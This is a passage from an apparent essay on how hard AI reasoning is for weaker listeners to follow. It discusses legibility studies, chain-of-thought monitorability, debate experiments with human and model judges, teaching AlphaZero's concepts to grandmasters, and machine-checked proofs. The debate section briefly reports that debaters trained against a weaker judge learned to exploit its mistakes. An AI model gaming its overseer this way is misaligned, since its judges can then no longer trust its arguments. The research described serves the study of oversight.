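Kim and Lee avoided the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver finds the answer, and a translator rewrites the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver answered 57.0% correctly, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. Their version of the older method reached 22.3%, although they note that it could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the loss. The result fits the theorems on time-bounded complexity, in which a short explanation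 can be hard to find but easy to write for someone who has already done the work. However, the verifier was a small language model, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

### How much of the reasoning a weaker model needs

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave a weaker model hints much like those in time-bounded complexity. They cut off a strong model's written reasoning at various points and had the weaker model finish the problem from the part before the cut. Their main score, transfer utility, is the weaker model's average accuracy over all the cuts, so it is high when even the early parts of the reasoning help.

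The dataset contained 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, but the correlation was only −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh in transfer utility, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, also among the four most accurate, ranked first and third. A strong model can therefore spell out its steps, but training it for correct answers does not ensure that it will.

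Two weak models, used as listeners, ranked the 12 explainers in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. This is at most weak evidence against making the measure relative to the listener, because both listeners were small language models and did not differ in the way a physicist and a layperson do.

Transfer utility is also not a count of bits, because the text is cut at percentages of its length. A tenth of OpenReasoning-32B's average output of 5,716 tokens (word fragments) is nearly as long as Gemma-3-12B's entire average output of 686 tokens.

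Roytburg and colleagues found that transfer utility helped predict whether weak models could verify reasoning in maths and logic, but it helped less on questions that depend on facts. This is to be expected, because a listener can check a calculation from the text alone but needs outside knowledge to check a fact.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines coverage relative to the listener's knowledge. The coverage score, from 0 to 4, rates whether someone with the same expertise as the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning to the answer without adding any non-trivial steps. Reasoning that meets this standard resembles a proof from the listener's premise base, but the score does not measure how many steps are missing.

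### Debates with human judges

Experiments on debate had given mixed results by 2024, according to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). Debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see, but the gains were small or absent when the judges could see everything the debaters saw.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 judgments from people without expertise in the subjects debated. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each copy defended one of two statements in three turns of at most 100 words. People chose the statement they believed, read one debate, and chose again. In a comparison condition, a single adviser argued for one of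 the statements, which could be the false one.

The table gives the share of correct choices. The last column is the probability of a change at least this large if the procedure had no effect.

| Procedure | Before | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
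| Debate, with a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Debate moved people towards the truth, but their accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing and ended only a little above it. The percentages in the first row are consistent with a group of 92 people. For a group of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy is about 47% to 68%, so guessing can't be ruled out.

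The third row shows accuracy on related questions, which bears on understanding. Someone who has learned from a debate that supersonic airliners once flew commercially, for example, should also do better on another question about them. Accuracy on such questions rose by eight points, but chance could easily produce a rise of this size, so the result does not support Carro and colleagues' conclusion that the benefit transfers.

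The single adviser did not help, as one would expect, since the judge has no reliable way to catch the adviser's false claims and so has no guarantee like soundness. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19, which people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. When the adviser argued against what people already believed, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among people with mainstream views, who were more often right to begin with, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

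Carro and colleagues also tried language models as judges, with inconsistent results. In one setting, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop may be due to chance. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly on their own, so they had much less room to improve than the people did.

Some of the panels in the study discussed the debate before deciding. When the panel members were alike, a lone member who was right gave way more often than a lone member who was wrong. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. Whether lies are harder to defend than to refute may therefore depend on who is judging.

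### Whether judges gain more from claims they can check

If debate works by narrowing a long argument to one small part, judges should gain most when the debaters make claims the judge can check locally. The best evidence on this comes from Elasky and colleagues, who used only models as judges. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. One model proposed and defended an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer.

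Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no significant difference in the other two. The score weights performance on right and wrong answers equally, so a judge that accepts everything does badly. In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before.

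In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, the critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge could trace the program on that input. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at this. The judge also took the critic's objections on trust and checked the answer much less often than it did without a critic.

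Checkable claims were not enough on their own, because both unsuccessful pairings worked on the same programming problems as one of the successful ones. The judge also had to do the checking, and the critic had to know something the judge did not. There were only five pairings, and these two conditions were always present or absent together, so one cannot tell which mattered more. Elasky and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would keep the models the same and vary how easily the judge could check the arguments.

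A single critique gave nearly all the benefit and used fewer resources than a longer debate, and adding rebuttals brought no measurable improvement. For the programming problems, this is consistent with the theory, because one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a program works on every input. Longer debates should matter for claims that take many rounds to narrow down, such as a claim about the number of primes below 16, but these tasks may not have involved such claims.

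The experiments also do not test the prediction from debate query complexity that the number of bits a judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the length of the full argument. The judges read whole transcripts, and the researchers did not vary the length of the underlying argument.

The judge's mistakes matter more when models are trained on the outcomes of debates. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues found in 2026 that training with a weaker model as the judge improved mathematical reasoning, but debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. The theorems rule this out by assuming that the judge gets the last step right.

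### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A chess study comes closest to testing distance conditional on an expert's knowledge. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players do not, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

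They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity that distinguishes the line of play AlphaZero chose from lines it rejected. This produced a great many candidates, which they filtered in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
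- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if the patterns in AlphaZero's own games described it better than the patterns in human games did. This removed 27.1% of the rest, so fewer than two in 100 candidates survived.

After 50 passes through a small set of well-chosen positions, the student network played positions of that type as well as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. Random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. The well-chosen examples served as hints that greatly reduced the computing time needed, a tradeoff that time-bounded complexity describes.

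The grandmasters first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. They then saw AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles, with no explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
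| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply at least 0.3 if one treats the concepts as independent. A gain this large would still be unlikely by chance.

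It is less clear what the players learned. Unlike the student network, the grandmasters had no control condition with random positions, so they may just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players this experienced.

The formal measures predict that a short message is enough for a listener who already knows nearly everything relevant. The message here was short. In one published example, AlphaZero's main line is 17 moves long, counting both sides. Choosing among about 30 legal moves takes roughly 5 bits, so four such lines contain about 340 bits. A beginner would probably learn very little from the same 340 bits. But the study included no weaker players, so it cannot show how the necessary message grows as the listener's knowledge shrinks. It also cannot show whether the teachability filter predicts what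 people can learn, because the grandmasters never saw the concepts that failed the filter.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, adds that in the final puzzles the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. One player rejected a pawn advance because the opponent could reply with a rook move that seemed to keep an extra pawn, but AlphaZero's analysis treated the rook as badly placed after that reply. In such cases the player had thought of the idea but gave it too low a probability.

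### Estimating bits for real readers

A language model is a practical way to estimate conditional description length. The surprisal of a word is the number of bits needed to encode it using the model, given everything before it. To estimate $K(x \mid y)$ for a particular listener, one could give the model a written account of what the listener knows, $y$, then add up the surprisals of the words in the explanation, $x$.

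Psycholinguists have long found that people spend longer, on average, on words with higher surprisal, which are harder to predict. But these studies usually calculate surprisal from the preceding text, which is the same for every reader, and not from what each reader knows. They also measure the time spent on individual words, not the time it takes to follow an argument. For example, the sentence "no schedule meets all the constraints" contains no surprising words, and a dispatcher can read it in two seconds without seeing why it is true.

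Simplicity Theory, a model of what people find surprising or relevant, uses two description lengths. Sileno and Dessalles (2023), in *From Probabilistic Programming to Complexity-based Programming*, define the unexpectedness of a situation $s$ as

$$U(s) = C_W(s) - C_D(s).$$

Here $C_W$ is the length of the shortest recipe by which the world, as the person understands it, could produce the situation. $C_D$ is the length of the shortest description the person could use to pick out the situation. In a fair lottery, 11111 and 64178 are equally hard to produce and have the same information content in Shannon's theory, but 11111 is much easier to describe and so seems more remarkable. According to Sileno and Dessalles, earlier work showed that unexpectedness predicts people's judgments about lottery draws and about coincidences, such as meeting a friend by chance in a foreign city.

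Suppose the scheduler has to drop one of the same eleven customers each day and drops the same one five days running. Five random choices would take $5\log_2 11$, or about 17 bits, to specify. The description "customer 7, every day" takes about 3.5 bits for the customer and a few more for the pattern, so it is around 10 bits shorter. That gives the dispatcher good reason to ask for an explanation.

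Unexpectedness therefore suggests when a listener will want an explanation, but it does not measure how long the explanation has to be. It predicts what people find remarkable, not their comprehension or reading time. In the software that Sileno and Dessalles describe, the programmer also has to supply the complexity of each fact. In one example, thinking of an eagle has a complexity of 4 bits and encountering one has a complexity of 12. Applying the theory to a particular dispatcher would require estimating such numbers from what that dispatcher knows.

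### From bits to minutes

Suzuki and Wang's figure of 4 billion bits for a year of reading day and night comes to about 127 bits a second. At 7 bits per stored character, that is 18 characters a second, or roughly 180 words a minute. A reader at this speed takes in about 650 to 1,400 bits of information a minute, by Shannon's estimate.

An explanation of 1,000 bits would then take about a minute, and the 340 bits of chess moves would take 15 to 30 seconds. The chess figure is too low. Schut and colleagues limited the number of puzzles because each one would take the grandmasters considerable time.

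The conversion relies on Shannon's estimate for ordinary English, but technical writing may carry more bits per character, and people read it more slowly. More importantly, the conversion includes only the time needed to read the words, whereas a dispatcher with a complete list of constraints mainly needs time to think.

Reading time can still matter when time is short. Kirchner and colleagues allowed 45 seconds, enough to read about 135 words at this speed. Some of the extra errors on the solutions optimized for correctness may therefore have come from their length alone, not from difficult reasoning.

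The experiment JenniferRM sketched in 2010 would be a more direct test if researchers also recorded what each listener knew beforehand and how long each took to understand. None of the experiments described here combined those two measurements with a count of bits.

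## Case reports from long machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, we can observe conviction separately from understanding, because a computer can check a proof that nobody has followed from beginning to end. Once a proof has passed the check, little doubt remains, so mathematicians who keep working on it are mostly trying to understand it.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that any smallest counterexample must contain one of about 1,500 arrangements of countries, and used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to rule these out.

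The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what counts as a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a mathematician can read all of it and see that it is right. Nobody could do this with the computer's part, so he concluded that the theorem rested partly on an experiment with a machine. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability is only a means of checking, and that a proof too long to read is still a proof.

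Teller's reply succeeds if a proof only has to convince people that a theorem is true. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the whole four-colour proof that a computer could check step by step, which answered most remaining worries about mistakes. But people also read proofs to find out why a theorem is true, and Gonthier's check did not make the 1976 argument any easier to understand.

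A problem about Pythagorean triples has the same form as the scheduler's. The problem is whether every whole number from 1 to $n$ can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$ all have the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A colouring that works up to 7,824 fits into 978 bytes, and a program can check it almost immediately. The proof that no colouring works up to 7,825 took about 200 terabytes. Reading it at 18 characters a second would take about 350,000 years.

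Heule and colleagues also produced a 68-gigabyte version from which a program can rebuild the full proof. The proof's conditional description length is far smaller, because a short program can find a refutation from scratch. None of these versions helps a reader understand why the limit is 7,824.

### How much longer formal proofs are

The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary text it formalizes. Nicolaas de Bruijn, who designed an early language for checking mathematics by computer, expected a factor of perhaps 10 or 20. He thought it would stay constant throughout a book, since later chapters can reuse earlier results. Freek Wiedijk later compared compressed files, to reduce the effect of spacing and long names, and found factors of around four.

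In 2026 AI systems formalized much larger bodies of work, the largest being the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and reverse, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification shows that every finite simple group is either in one of 18 infinite families or among 26 exceptions. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that turned it into about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

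The other famous case is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote a complete proof in Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* also gives figures for a textbook-like source, an online reference work on algebraic geometry.

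| Source | Printed pages | Lines of Lean | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification of finite simple groups | 15,000 | 43.1 million | 2,900 |
| Stacks Project | 7,500 | 16 million | 2,100 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, counting only Andrew Wiles's proof | 129 | 13.4 million | 104,000 |

If a printed page has 40 lines, the first two rows come to about 70 and 50 lines of code per printed line. These figures can't be compared directly with Wiedijk's, because lines of code are often short and nobody has compressed the files. The AI agents may also have written longer proofs than necessary. The code also has to include background that the printed pages omit, and the project site by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, lists 715 papers and books.

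The page count for the classification is also uncertain. Scientific American reported in 2015 that some people put it closer to 10,000 pages, which would raise the ratio to 4,300 lines per page.

The figure for Fermat's Last Theorem is so large mostly because the formal proof had to include the large literature that Wiles's specialist readers already accepted. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was already formalizing the theorem, says in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the formalized material amounts to thousands of pages. At 2,100 to 2,900 lines per page, 13.4 million lines would correspond to about 4,600 to 6,400 pages, which is consistent with his description.

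The same theorem is therefore 129 pages away for a specialist, thousands of pages away for a mathematician who needs the background, and millions of lines away for a checker that starts from the axioms. The same kind of lengthening makes experts' arguments hard to debate in front of laypeople. Even a mathematical education may not be enough to follow the short version. Buzzard was a second-year graduate student when Wiles announced the proof in three lectures in 1993. He found the first lecture completely incomprehensible and skipped the other two.

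### What the checks added

Buzzard compiled Anthropic's code and confirmed that it passes. On a 96-core machine, this took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Lean's whole mathematics library. But he wrote on Xena that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the work. He had already been 99.9% sure that the proof was right, and most number theorists had been completely sure. Confirming something you are 99.9% sure of gives you only 0.0014 bits of information.

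The check also left much of Buzzard's project undone. Buzzard has £1 million over five years to formalize a proof, and promised the funder a document that would let people explore the modern version of the argument. Anthropic's code follows a 1995 exposition instead, and Buzzard doubts that the company will write a guide to the modern version, though it did supply web pages that make the code easier to browse. *Why the Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem Doesn't Need to Be Enhanced*, a 2019 column in Quanta Magazine, argued that people who try to make the proof more reliable misunderstand why it matters.

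That seems too dismissive of checking in general. Wiles's first version had a gap, which was found a few months after the lectures and took about a year to close. The classification was a more serious risk, because its proof is scattered over hundreds of articles. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* uses its history to examine the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics. When Axiom's agents translated the articles into Lean, they found many minor mistakes, such as errors in tables and missing conditions. They also had to depart from the published argument in 34 more noteworthy places. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton and colleagues proved in a different way.

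The 15,000 printed pages had gaps, so strictly speaking they were not a proof and never gave an upper bound on proof length, as the 43.1 million lines of Lean code do. Group theorists still learned the strategy of the classification from the printed pages. A text can therefore give a reader considerable understanding without giving sufficient grounds for conviction, while most of the Lean code gives those grounds but little understanding.

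### A refutation that became simpler within days

The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis shows how quickly an estimate of inferential distance can fall. Anthropic says an internal model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October 2026, after writing 14 million tokens with no human input. At three quarters of a word per token, reading that much text nonstop at 180 words a minute would take about 40 days. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

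OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, along with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound. Lance Fortnow reported on Computational Complexity that by 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof designed to be simple. He recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the result. Fortnow had not verified the original proof, but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. In this case conviction came before explanation, which other researchers began to provide within two days.

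Both follow-up proofs give up the best running time for simplicity, so they are not shorter proofs of exactly the same theorem. But the hypothesis is false if any algorithm runs in time $2^{o(n)}$, and the weaker bounds are enough to show that. Writing a simpler proof also requires the ability to reconstruct the argument, which is much better evidence of understanding than a successful check. OpenAI has arranged for three theorists to verify and study its proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who introduced the hypothesis in 1999.

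The length of a known proof is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. The model's 14 million tokens are an even worse guide to that length, because they record a search and probably include many dead ends. Anyone who had used them to judge how far the refutation was from what theorists already knew would have greatly overestimated the distance. Similarly, an AI system's first explanation of a decision may be long only because nobody has yet looked for a better one.

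Simplification can also be slow or incomplete. In 1997 four mathematicians reduced the four colour theorem's list of arrangements to 633, but they still needed a computer, and nobody has found a proof that a person could survey. A group of mathematicians has been rewriting the classification of finite simple groups for decades and was still only partway through in 2015 (Thomas 2015, *Rewriting the enormous theorem*). By then, four experts had published a 350-page overview, about a fortieth the length of the original, which helps readers find their way around the proof but does not replace it. Much shorter proofs of both theorems may still exist.

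### Asking authors to show that they understand

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks for evidence of understanding in addition to a proof. Each paper submitted for 2027 needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the main reason is to make sure that authors understand their result and can present it properly. AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee worries that authors who do this could not answer basic questions at the conference.

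STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the paper to contain every proof, and authors may not use the video to add a missing argument or correct a mistake. Reviewers may now reject a paper just because the talk in the video is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. AI may help to prepare the slides, but a human author has to give the talk and appear on screen.

The committee was concerned about the number of submissions as well as about understanding. It limited each author to five papers because it expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. STOC's public list has 1,665. At 25 minutes each, the videos would run for almost 700 hours in total, but reviewers don't have to watch them.

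A recorded talk is also a limited test. Nobody can interrupt a video, so an author could rehearse an explanation without being able to answer questions about it. The video is also meant to show what the author understands. Whether a reviewer can use the idea would be a better test of the explanation, and a reviewer who finds the talk clear may still be unable to do so.

Other mathematicians have asked for the same separation. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations to AI companies, lists an author's three traditional duties as understanding the argument, verifying it and taking responsibility for it. It holds that human understanding remains "of paramount importance". A request for mathematicians' views had drawn more than 600 replies, though people who care strongly about the issue were probably more likely to answer. Hexagon, the repository that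 labels papers by how far people understand them, does no peer review and does not treat acceptance as a judgment that a paper is correct. A reader may learn from a label that people understand only parts of a paper, and still need a separate reason, such as a Lean proof, to believe it.

### The statement a computer checks

Someone can rely on a machine-checked proof without reading it if they trust Lean's kernel, the program that checks each step, and confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they care about. The second check matters because the kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. It is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement fits on one line, but for the classification a reader also has to check the definitions of the 18 families and the 26 exceptions. Szeider checked the Lean statement of OpenAI's refutation and found that it correctly expresses the intended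 result, with the weaker bound.

Mathematicians can divide the work in this way because they largely agree on the axioms and can state a theorem exactly. The scheduler's verdict is one of the few AI decisions that come close to meeting these conditions. A checker can confirm that no schedule satisfies the 561 constraints, just as one confirmed that no colouring works up to 7,825. But it cannot confirm that the constraints describe the depot correctly, so it would miss the abolished rule about idle vans.

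Most decisions that people want an AI system to explain have no exact statement to check. No accepted set of axioms would let anyone prove that a customer would rather wait until Thursday, or that one customer's delivery matters more than another's. A dispatcher therefore cannot use a checker to confirm that such a decision is right and work out the reasons later. Few dispatchers could get the kind of help that made the refutation simpler, from leading theorists willing to spend two days looking for a better explanation.
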